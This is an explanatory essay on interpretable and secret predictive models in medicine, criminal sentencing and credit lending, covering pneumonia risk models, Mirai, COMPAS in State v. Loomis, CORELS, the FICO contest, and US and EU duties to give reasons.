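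Other graphs looked suspicious too. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no patients in that range. The database recorded both normal and missing heart rates as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero. The risk score also jumped at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues wondered whether retirement and changes in insurance explained the first jump, and whether doctors treated people over 85 differently, but they could not rule out quirks in the data.

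The original team had readable models but had not recognised the problems with lung disease and chest pain. Its rule-based models averaged about 204 rules each, which may be more than anyone checked closely. The 2015 paper also has a harder example, a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. It was about as accurate as boosted trees (0.7833 against 0.7835) but had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues explained it by listing the terms that mattered most for each patient. Such a list could help a doctor understand a single prediction, but it offers much less protection against a dangerous pattern that nobody has noticed.

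### Whether a trial would have been enough

The team wanted a model that researchers and doctors could read, in order to keep patients safe. Caruana and colleagues describe the decision as an effort to "do no harm". They made no argument from dignity or autonomy, such as that patients were owed reasons or needed them to choose a treatment. Their case for readability would therefore be much weaker if another method could show that the network was safe. The philosopher Alex John London defends accurate black boxes in medicine on similar grounds.

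Caruana (2017) took the stricter view in a conference talk, saying that even a model with an AUC of 0.95, built on data from a million patients, should not be used on patients until a human expert could understand and edit it.

Better data might have removed the asthma error. Cooper and colleagues pointed out in 1997 that the ideal data would come from randomly assigning patients to hospital or home, which would be unethical because some very sick people would go home. Records that include patients treated at home are a partial substitute, and the 2,287-patient study had them. It also counted an emergency admission to intensive care for respiratory failure as a bad outcome, so patients saved by intensive care no longer looked low-risk. But doctors had still chosen who went home, and they presumably kept most of the riskier asthma patients in hospital.

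The 1997 paper also proposed an ethical trial in which doctors would be randomly assigned to see the model's predictions or not, and the researchers would compare how their patients did. Such a trial was practical. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial of another mortality model, with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which using the model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being.

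A trial of the neural network could have caught the asthma error, but perhaps only after it had hurt someone. If asthma patients were a small share of the total, the trial could also have missed the error, because the average result might have improved while they did worse, and researchers would have seen this only by examining them separately. Many doctors would have overruled a "low risk" score for someone with asthma, which would have protected those patients but hidden the fault. They would have been less likely to overrule an error that sounded medically plausible, and a person reading the model might accept that kind of error too. A readable model therefore still needs a trial, but reading it first lets people remove some dangerous patterns before any patient is exposed to them.

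### Mammograms and the cost of a simpler model

Mirai is a neural network that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years from the four X-ray images of a routine screening, without giving reasons for its scores. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening*, a review, reports that in one comparison Mirai had a five-year AUC of 0.67, against 0.61 for Tyrer-Cuzick, a standard clinical risk model.

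Mirai evidently relies partly on differences between the left and right breasts. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) replaced the images of one breast with mirror images of the other, and Mirai then consistently predicted low risk, even for women with lesions that needed attention.

They then built a simpler model, AsymMirai, around those differences. It keeps the layers of Mirai that convert each image into numerical features, compares the features at matching places on the left and right, and finds the small window where they differ most. It does this for both standard views and averages the two results. A radiologist can see the chosen windows as red boxes on the mammogram, which show where the score actually came from. The features inside the boxes are still unreadable, so the radiologist can't tell what kind of difference the model found.

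| Years ahead | Mirai AUC | AsymMirai AUC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.05 |

The one-year results cover 16,314 patients and the later ones cover fewer, but all five differences are statistically significant. They are at least ten times the 0.004 gap in the emergency-department study and nearly as large as Mirai's lead over Tyrer-Cuzick, although that lead was measured in a different group of women.

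In return, radiologists can see some of the model's mistakes. Donnelly and colleagues show two false alarms, one caused by an implant missing from one of the images and the other by poor positioning. Mirai correctly gave the first woman a low score, but it also scored the second too high, and radiologists could not have seen the problem from its score alone.

Testing accuracy separately for each group revealed another fault that looking at the model's reasoning through the boxes would have missed. AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.73 for White patients and 0.63 for African American patients, and Mirai had a similar gap (0.77 against 0.69). African American patients made up less than 4% of the data used to train the layers the two models share.

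Later researchers have built on AsymMirai's central idea. *STA-Risk* (2025) and *VMRA-MaR* (2025) describe models that track left-right differences over successive screenings, and the model in *VMRA-MaR* gives extra weight to differences that stay in the same place. In *Mammo-FM* (2025), Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues rebuilt Mirai and AsymMirai on a new image model trained with mammograms and radiologists' reports. Their versions can highlight the sentences in a woman's report that correspond to the visual features behind her score. This may help explain what the model found, though a neural network also does the matching.

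Other researchers have kept Mirai as a black box and tested it in new settings. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk*, a study of 3,110 Mexican women, reported an AUC of only 0.63, so good results in one population may not carry over to another. Chung, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, used Mirai at an American hospital that serves many people with public insurance or none. It scored 4,145 mammograms as they came in and flagged 525 women as high-risk. On certain days, the hospital offered flagged women an immediate reading and, if necessary, further imaging the same day, and 100 accepted. Among those who needed a biopsy, the median wait fell from 59 days to 20.

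Mirai's scores affected only how soon women were seen, and radiologists still read every mammogram. The model failed to flag eight of the 25 women whose cancers the screening found, so those eight went through the hospital's usual process and missed the chance of a faster diagnosis. By contrast, a wrongly low score in the pneumonia project could have sent a dangerously ill patient home.

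## A secret risk score in a Wisconsin sentencing

The pneumonia study's neural network was too complex for anyone to understand. COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts and prisons, is probably simple enough to understand, but the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court had to decide whether a judge could use a COMPAS score when sentencing a man who couldn't inspect the formula.

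### What COMPAS measures

Northpointe, now called equivant, sells COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) says the software dates to 1998 and has assessed more than a million people.

Officials fill in a 137-item questionnaire using the person's criminal file and an interview. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* gives examples of the items, including whether the person's parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The software produces separate scores for the risk of any new crime and the risk of violent crime. Each score runs from 1 to 10, where 1–4 is low risk, 5–7 is medium and 8–10 is high.

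Northpointe has published an outline of the formula. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, give the version for violent crime, which amounts to:

raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

Each w is a weight, and the last three terms are subtotals of questionnaire answers. The company does not disclose the weights or how it calculates the subtotals from the answers. Rudin concludes from the documentation that COMPAS would be an interpretable model if its owner published it.

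The outline may be wrong. Rudin and colleagues checked it against records from Broward County, Florida. For someone with no earlier arrests, age and age at first arrest are the same, so if the outline were right, the lowest score at each age should lie on a straight line. Instead, the lowest raw score for general crime dropped by about 0.056 per year of age up to 33, but by only 0.021 per year after 50. The researchers could not confirm that the outline was wrong, because only the company can see the formula.

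### State v. Loomis

According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The presentence report included COMPAS scores, which were high on every scale, and a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.

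The prosecutor still told the judge that the scores were relevant to the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The sentences added up to six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the score had violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He said he could not check the accuracy of a secret score, that it described groups of people and not him, and that it counted his sex against him. The lawyers disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis's side thought being male raised the score, while the state said officials compared men only with other men.

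The court rejected all three arguments. Loomis's report listed 21 questions with his answers, including that he had 12 previous arrests, so he could have corrected any mistakes. He and the judge had seen the same document. The score was one factor among several, and the justices thought that more information would help a judge fit the sentence to the individual. They also accepted that a score that ignored sex would be less accurate for both men and women, because men reoffend more often.

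The trial judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score. There is therefore no good evidence that COMPAS lengthened the sentence.

The court did set limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

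- the company has kept the weighting of the factors secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- its developers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

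Freeman's *Algorithmic Injustice* (2016) objects that the court misapplied precedent and offered little more than warning labels. EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016) quotes the law professor Danielle Citron, who doubts that such labels work, because people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction. Loomis's case supports her doubt, since both the prosecutor and the judge cited his scores even though his report carried a warning against using them to decide whether to send someone to prison. Judges who are told that the weights are secret also still don't know how much to discount the score.

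Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked but learned little. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about it, but the court refused, over Abrahamson's dissent.

### Whether secrecy bought accuracy

Courts might have a reason to tolerate the secret formula if it predicted crime much better than a public one could. Dressel and Farid (2018) tested this in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. They first asked 400 people online to each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predict who would commit another crime within two years. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that the participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. Dressel and Farid then built a simple formula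 with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, and found it "nearly equivalent" to COMPAS.

In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant called it misleading to say that COMPAS uses 137 inputs, because most of the questions assess needs and do not affect the risk score. This seems correct, since Rudin and colleagues count about 26 questionnaire items and two ages in each of the general and violent scores. But COMPAS still has about 28 inputs and little or no advantage over a two-input formula.

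Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, had already found something even simpler. Their algorithm, CORELS, searches for short lists of if-then rules. They used records of 6,907 people whom Broward County had scored with COMPAS, and predicted who would face a new charge within two years. This is a typical result:

1. If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict a new charge.
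2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The first rule is plainly objectionable because it flags every man under 21, including those with no record, and a defence lawyer could challenge it in court. The list would probably have flagged Loomis too, under the third rule, so a public score might not have helped him.

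CORELS scores each list by adding its error rate to a penalty for each rule, here 0.005, and lower scores are better. It can prove that no other list scores better on its training data. CORELS builds lists from the top down, and the first rule that fits a person determines the prediction, so later rules cannot undo an earlier rule's mistakes. A list therefore cannot score lower than the total of the mistakes and penalties from its opening rules.

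Suppose, with invented figures, that the best complete list so far has a combined error and penalty of 0.350. If the first two rules of another list already misclassify 34.5% of people, any list that begins with them must total at least 0.345 + 0.010 = 0.355. CORELS can discard all of those lists without examining them. It also drops rules that cover too few people to be worth their penalty, and when the same rules appear in several orders it keeps only the best order. Once it has examined or ruled out every list, the best one found must be optimal. The proof applies only to the training records, the chosen penalty and the conditions the researchers let the algorithm use.

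Accuracy on new people needs a separate test. Angelino and colleagues ran ten, each time holding back a different tenth of the records:

| Method | Correct predictions | Test |
|---|---|---|
| CORELS rule lists | 66.5% | Angelino and colleagues |
| COMPAS (medium or high counts as "yes") | 66.0% | Angelino and colleagues |
| COMPAS | 65% | Dressel and Farid |
| Online participants | 62% | Dressel and Farid |
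| Predicting no new charge for everyone | 54% | Calculated from Angelino and colleagues' data |

The half-point gap between CORELS and COMPAS is effectively a tie, since each method's accuracy varied by nearly two points from one test group to another. Random forests and other standard algorithms did no better. A CORELS list that used only age and prior offences was also about as accurate as COMPAS.

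These comparisons have some weaknesses. CORELS was trained on Broward County's own records, which may have given it an advantage over a score built elsewhere. A yes-or-no test also ignores the differences between COMPAS's ten levels, so it could miss an advantage COMPAS has in ranking people. Both research teams used data compiled by the news organisation ProPublica, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important error in how ProPublica assembled its two-year data sets. The error probably affects the absolute figures more than the comparison, because the researchers tested COMPAS and its rivals on the same people.

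Abrahamson's opinion in Loomis cites an earlier study, from 2014, in which a model with four inputs (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. The evidence so far suggests that Wisconsin gained no accuracy by using a secret model.

### Errors that people could not challenge

Officials are more likely to make a mistake on a longer questionnaire. If they enter 1% of answers wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error. If only 28 inputs affect the score, about 25% of scores will have at least one wrong input. For the three inputs in the CORELS list, the figure is 3%.

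Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, found one of these errors. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), by a lawyer he wrote to, describes his case. Rodríguez had been in prison since he was 16 for his part in a robbery in which a man died. He had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction, and he trained service dogs for wounded veterans. In July 2016 the parole board refused to release him, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

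The person who filled in the form had answered "yes" to question 19, which asks whether the prisoner appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". Rodríguez could see that answer but not how much it mattered, so he compared his form with those of other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another man's score fell from 8 to 1 when an official changed that single answer from "yes" to "no".

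In September the official responsible for Rodríguez's form agreed in writing that the answer should change, but nobody recalculated the score. Rodríguez went back to the board in January 2017 with the old score, explained why it was wrong, and got parole. Nobody can know whether a correct score would have freed him six months earlier.

The Wisconsin court had treated the chance to check one's answers as an important safeguard. Rodríguez had that chance, but he also needed to show that the wrong answer had changed his score, and he could do so only because other prisoners shared their forms. A published formula would have let him calculate the correct score himself, though it would not have fixed the prison's administrative failure to correct its records.

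Errors can also make people look safer than they are. Rudin and colleagues found a man in Broward County with the lowest possible score, although his record included cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery of a pregnant woman. They argue that such a low score should be impossible with a record like his unless someone entered the data wrongly or left some out. That argument relies partly on the company's documentation, which their own work on age gives reason to doubt, and outsiders cannot check it.

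Typing errors can happen with public formulas too. In California, someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history while calculating a much simpler score, and the defendant was free before trial when he murdered a bystander. But if the formula is simple and public, a lawyer on either side can redo the calculation before the hearing.

Secrecy also made it harder to settle whether COMPAS was racially biased. *Algorithmic fairness* describes ProPublica's finding that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been given a high score. The CORELS lists produce a similar gap using only age, sex and prior offences, because Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had more recorded prior crimes (4.4 against 2.6). Since the lists show their inputs, people can argue about whether a court should use them. With COMPAS, they cannot tell how much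 of the gap comes from age and prior crimes and how much from questions about money or family.

### The case for trade secrets

American law protects trade secrets mainly to encourage companies to invest in new products. Rudin and colleagues accept that COMPAS took years of research and that protecting such work can be reasonable. But they argue that courts no longer need this incentive, because academics will build equally accurate models at no cost to the justice system.

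Courts could also protect a formula from competitors without hiding it from defendants. The Washington Monthly article proposes protective orders, which let the defence examine a secret but not pass it on. The maker of STRmix, a program that analyses DNA evidence, already gives defendants access on these terms and still claims 54% of the American market. But STRmix's developer says his business depends on training and support, so a leak might hurt equivant more if most of COMPAS's value lies in a formula short enough to copy onto a page.

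### Risk scores since the ruling

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, which left Wisconsin's ruling in place, according to Wikipedia's article *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. *Algorithmic fairness* (2025) reports that judges and parole boards have since come to rely more on risk scores.

New York's parole board was still using a version of COMPAS in 2023, when the law professor Martha Rayner criticised its secrecy (Fordham Law News, 2023, in *Times Union*). Prisoners there have had some success in court. In August 2021 the Supreme Court of the State of New York (2021), a trial court despite its name, granted a prisoner's petition in a parole case. It ruled on issues including the use of COMPAS and whether the board's reasons were detailed enough.

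Louisiana gives a risk score much more power than Wisconsin's court allowed at sentencing. Gadget Review describes Alonzo Allen, who got parole in 2021 with a moderate score on the state's tool, TIGER. He has since stayed sober, worked as a truck driver and complied with his parole conditions. Under the state's current law, the same score would have made him ineligible. The economist Megan Stevenson says that TIGER relies heavily on employment history and drug convictions, so critics know at least some of what determines the score. But prisoners with moderate scores are worse off than Rodríguez was at his second hearing, because a parole board can no longer hear their case and decide to release them anyway.

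## Credit scoring and the legal duty to give reasons

Lenders have less freedom than Wisconsin's courts, which could use a risk score without telling the defendant how it worked. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit has to give specific reasons, and in the European Union people can demand an explanation of an automated credit assessment. Neither duty requires a particular kind of model, so a lender can build one that people can read, or keep a black box and work out reasons for its decisions afterwards.

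### The 2018 FICO contest

FICO, which produces the most widely used consumer credit score in the United States, held a public contest on this problem in 2018. It supplied real applications for home equity lines of credit, which let people borrow against the value of their homes. Entrants had to predict which applicants would repay, and to explain both their model as a whole and its individual predictions. They were expected to build a black box and then explain it, but a team from Duke University instead built a model that people could understand directly.

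In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the team argues that most algorithms, including interpretable ones, perform almost equally well when each input already means something to a person, as all 23 did here. Its entry was a two-layer additive risk model. The first layer sorts the inputs into small groups, such as late payments or recent applications for credit. Each group has its own model, which adds up points and converts them into a risk between 0 and 1. The second layer multiplies each group's risk by a weight, adds the results to a constant and converts the total into a chance of default.

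The real model has ten groups. This example has three, with invented numbers:

| Group | Points | Group risk | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.4 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| Card balances | 1.1 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 1.50 |
| Length of credit history | −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| Constant | | | | −2.40 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.31** |

Both layers use the same conversion as the emergency-department example, so a total of 0.31 means a 58% chance of default. A loan officer with a calculator could work out that if the applicant paid off enough card debt to bring the points for balances down to −0.4, that group's risk would fall to 0.40 and the chance of default to about 40%.

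FICO also wanted some inputs to affect the prediction in only one direction. For example, an extra late payment could never lower the predicted risk. A similar constraint would have stopped the pneumonia models from treating asthma as a factor that lowers risk.

The Duke model's AUC was about 0.80, according to *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), a later paper by the team. A rival entry from IBM was much simpler, with just two rules of three conditions each. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports that these rules were right 72% of the time on this data set, while the best model of any kind, including black boxes, managed about 74%.

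The Duke team objected that IBM's rules would rank applicants poorly. This is a weakness because a lender may want to charge riskier borrowers more or change its cut-off later, and the two rules can only sort people into "yes" and "no". The contest data contained roughly equal numbers of good and bad borrowers, so a yes-or-no model with 72% accuracy would have an AUC of about 0.72, compared with 0.80 for the Duke model. That gap is larger than the gap in accuracy between IBM's rules and the best model.

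IBM's entry won first place. The judges showed each model's explanations, without its predictions, to data scientists who knew the field and asked them to work out what the model would predict. Two short rules do very well on a test like that. FICO gave the Duke team a separate recognition award for its transparent model and interactive display.

The judges' test, like the tasks in Bell and colleagues' user study, measures whether people can predict a model's output, not whether a refused applicant could use its explanations to find a mistake. The Duke team also doubted that FICO would want to publish a fully readable model even if one existed, which suggests that a lender might need a legal reason to publish one.

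### Specific reasons under American law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, Regulation B, require a lender that turns down an application to state its principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender cannot satisfy Regulation B just by citing its internal policies or saying that the applicant's score was too low.

Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the rule, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. But a lender that uses the CFPB's sample form cannot just tick the closest reason on the list. If it considers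 only references from banks, it must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

Lenders usually express these reasons as standard phrases, called reason codes. With a points-based scorecard, the official interpretation lets them choose the codes in more than one way. They can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. In this invented example, the two methods give different answers:

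| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 20 | 45 | 25 | 60 | **40** |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 45 | **30** | 50 | 35 |
| Recent applications | 30 | 35 | 5 | 40 | 10 |
| Late payments | 50 | 55 | 5 | 60 | 10 |

The first method ranks length of credit history first, while the second ranks card balances first. Both answers are accurate, but an applicant told only about credit history might wait several years when paying off a card would have helped sooner. Even a completely readable model therefore leaves the lender some choice about which reasons to give.

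A black box has no points to compare, so the lender needs a post-hoc method to explain its decisions. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, write that credit-risk teams have widely adopted one called SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs. It starts from a baseline prediction, adds the applicant's details one at a time and records how far each one moves the prediction. The order affects the result, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. Exact calculations can require a lot of computation.

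Suppose a model gives an ordinary applicant a 10% chance of default. High card balances alone raise this to 14%, a short credit history alone raises it to 12%, and the two together raise it to 30%. The balances add 4 percentage points if SHAP adds them first and 18 if it adds them second, so it assigns them the average, 11, and assigns the other 9 to the short history. These contributions add up to the full 20-point increase, but an applicant with both problems who brought the balances down to an ordinary level would reduce the risk by 18 points, not 11.

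The notice would correctly list both factors but would not show that most of the drop in the score came from their combination. An explainable boosting machine with a pair term would show this to the lender's staff, but the lender would not have to tell the applicant. The American rule therefore gives lenders little incentive to use a model that provides better explanations than the notice requires.

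### Federal guidance in 2026

CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders had to give specific reasons even when their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. As ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported, a lender could not excuse itself on the grounds that its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". In a second circular in 2023, the CFPB applied the same duty to lenders using the sample forms. It explained that the notices were meant to expose discrimination and to help people improve their credit or correct a lender's mistakes.

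The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau explained that it wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It did not specifically criticize the two circulars and described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both as withdrawn in April 2026. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, writes that in May 2026 the bureau issued a "Circular 2026-03" with much the same message. This may be a mistaken reference to the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, and relying on it without confirmation from the CFPB would be unwise.

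Lenders still have to give accurate and specific reasons, because withdrawing guidance does not repeal the law. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, effective July 21. The changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes, and do not change the duty to give reasons.

One of those changes may still make the notices less useful. The new rule removes the "effects test", under which a lender could violate the regulation with a neutral-looking policy that disadvantaged a protected group. An applicant whose notice reveals a factor with that effect now has less chance of winning a complaint under Regulation B.

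Enforcement is also weaker. The CFPB said in the same 2025 notice that it would limit its enforcement to what the law requires, noting that other federal agencies and the states have overlapping powers. NCLC (2025), a consumer-law centre, advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. A court might well find the 2022 reasoning persuasive, since it follows closely from the regulation's requirement for accurate reasons, but a borrower first has to bring a case.

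Other authorities have become more active. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November about rent and employment records, which can stand in for characteristics that lenders may not lawfully use. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. A Colorado law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 will require more than a list of reasons. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and give them a way to correct mistakes.

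Colorado's approach should help people find wrong entries, but, like Glenn Rodríguez, they may still struggle to prove that an error changed the result.

### The European right to an explanation

European law starts from data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits when a company can make significant decisions about someone solely by automated means. Where it allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. They can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

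Credit agencies had a way to avoid the duty to give reasons. SCHUFA, a large German agency, scored a loan applicant whom a lender then refused. When the applicant asked how the score worked, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, arguing that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice rejected that argument. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with a person. Without that rule, the lender might have been unable to explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency would have had no duty to do so.

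The SCHUFA ruling left open how much a company has to explain. The Court took up that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, February 2025), a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator had refused a customer the contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also showed a very good credit standing, the opposite of what it had apparently told the operator.

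In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency owed CK a better explanation. The agency told her nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK went to court again, and the judges asked the EU Court what she was entitled to.

The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. CK had to be able to understand which of her personal data the agency had used, and the agency could not refuse to explain the calculation because it was complex. Legal scholars often connect such rights with human dignity, but the Court's main argument was the practical one that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it.

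An expert in the Austrian case had recommended giving CK the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers. The EU Court decided that a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It suggested the agency might instead tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

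The Court was right that a formula alone would be useless to most people, although an expert working for them could use it to recalculate the score. CK's case shows the danger of relying on a simple summary, because "equal weighting" was easy to understand but did not explain the result. The judges dealt with this partly by requiring the agency to explain the discrepancy.

### Trade secrets and alternative outcomes

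Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more. Austrian law supported this argument, since it generally denied people access to information that would reveal a company's secrets. The EU Court held that this blanket rule was unlawful. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

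Loomis got no such review of the COMPAS formula. Under the European procedure, someone independent can at least check whether a company's explanation matches its calculation, but this takes time and expertise. In CK's case, which arose from a phone contract, more than five years passed between the 2019 victory and the EU ruling.

A lender can follow the Court's suggestion about different data even if its model is a black box. It can change one input, run the model again and report the result, which is completely accurate for that particular change. For example, the lender might tell a rejected applicant that the application would have succeeded with €2,000 less debt.

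Deciding which change to report is difficult because thousands of combinations might reverse a decision. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* points out that a helpful choice depends on how hard each change would be for that person. One borrower can easily pay off a card but cannot move house, while another may be about to move anyway. A change that the person cannot make may still be worth knowing about. The expert's list of the data behind CK's score included her date of birth, address and sex. If a different address would have got her the contract, knowing this would not help her obtain one, but it would give her something specific to dispute.

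### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a further right. People can ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on output from certain high-risk systems, including most that assess people's creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

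People can exercise this right against the organisation that used the system, such as a bank, even if the decision was not fully automated. A bank that has an employee approve each refusal might escape the GDPR's rules on automated decisions but would still owe an explanation under Article 86. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so in a case like CK's the GDPR would come first.

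The date when Article 86 starts to apply to credit scoring is not entirely clear. The Act's original timetable set it at August 2, 2026, but an amendment passed that year postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a borrower could argue that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk were also postponed. December 2027 is therefore the safer date to expect lenders to comply.

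### How finance professionals rank explanations

Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 people who work with AI in finance, including bank managers, developers and consultants, between April and November 2025. They asked each person to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and then explain their ranking.

Many participants in the study by Evite and colleagues saw more than a simple choice between accuracy and explainability. They treated accuracy and compliance as conditions a system had to meet before anyone would consider using it. Ease of understanding then determined whether staff would adopt the system and could defend its decisions. Evite and colleagues call this a trilemma between accuracy, compliance and ease of understanding. Some participants ranked compliance low, but only because they took it for granted.

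This may help explain the survey in which most bank executives were willing to accept a black box. An executive can prefer a black box and still be unable to get it approved. One consultant who certifies AI systems told the researchers that a financial system without explainability would not get approval. Two bank project managers said that European supervisors do not allow black boxes in decision-making. They were describing how they understand supervision to work, not quoting a rule, but a bank that believes their account will probably choose its models accordingly.

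Another developer described a project in Asia, where a bank used a black-box model to find customers for credit cards. The model's inputs included how often people logged in to the bank's app and used cash machines. The number of cardholders grew by 40%, and the developer reported that the bank stayed within its accepted level of risk. But the business team could not follow the developer's SHAP charts because they were used to regression coefficients. The developer had to translate each chart by hand into a description of how an input affected the result.

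Some firms now use language models for this translation. One interviewee did so to make SHAP values easier to read, while another warned that the resulting explanation might have little to do with the input and that people had to keep checking it. A black box could then produce the score, SHAP approximate the reasons for it, and a language model rewrite those reasons for the borrower. The letter could be fluent and plausible even if SHAP or the language model had introduced an error.

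The interviews help show how these pressures arise, but not how common they are. The sample was small and mostly European, and the researchers chose not to analyze the rankings statistically. Interviewees may also have been reluctant to mention failed projects or compliance problems.

### What the duty does to the choice of model

A duty to give reasons makes a completely unexplained black box hard to defend, but it doesn't necessarily lead lenders to use interpretable models. In the United States, a lender can satisfy the form of the rule with up to four short phrases, which SHAP can produce as easily as a scorecard can. The applicant has no practical way to tell which kind of model was used or whether the phrases describe it accurately. European law is more demanding because the explanation must describe what the company actually did, and a court can scrutinize a claim of secrecy. Even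 so, a lender could probably use a black box and still comply by reporting how different data would have changed the result.

Supervisors who examine a model before a bank uses it may have more influence on design. Evite and colleagues note that scorecards and other readable models remain common in regulated credit risk because they are easy to audit. One interviewee from a market with a "weak" regime said that regulators there did not really ask how the model worked. Both observations fit the idea that banks choose readable models when an expert will question them, although 20 interviews cannot rule out other explanations, such as habit or the cost of replacing old systems.

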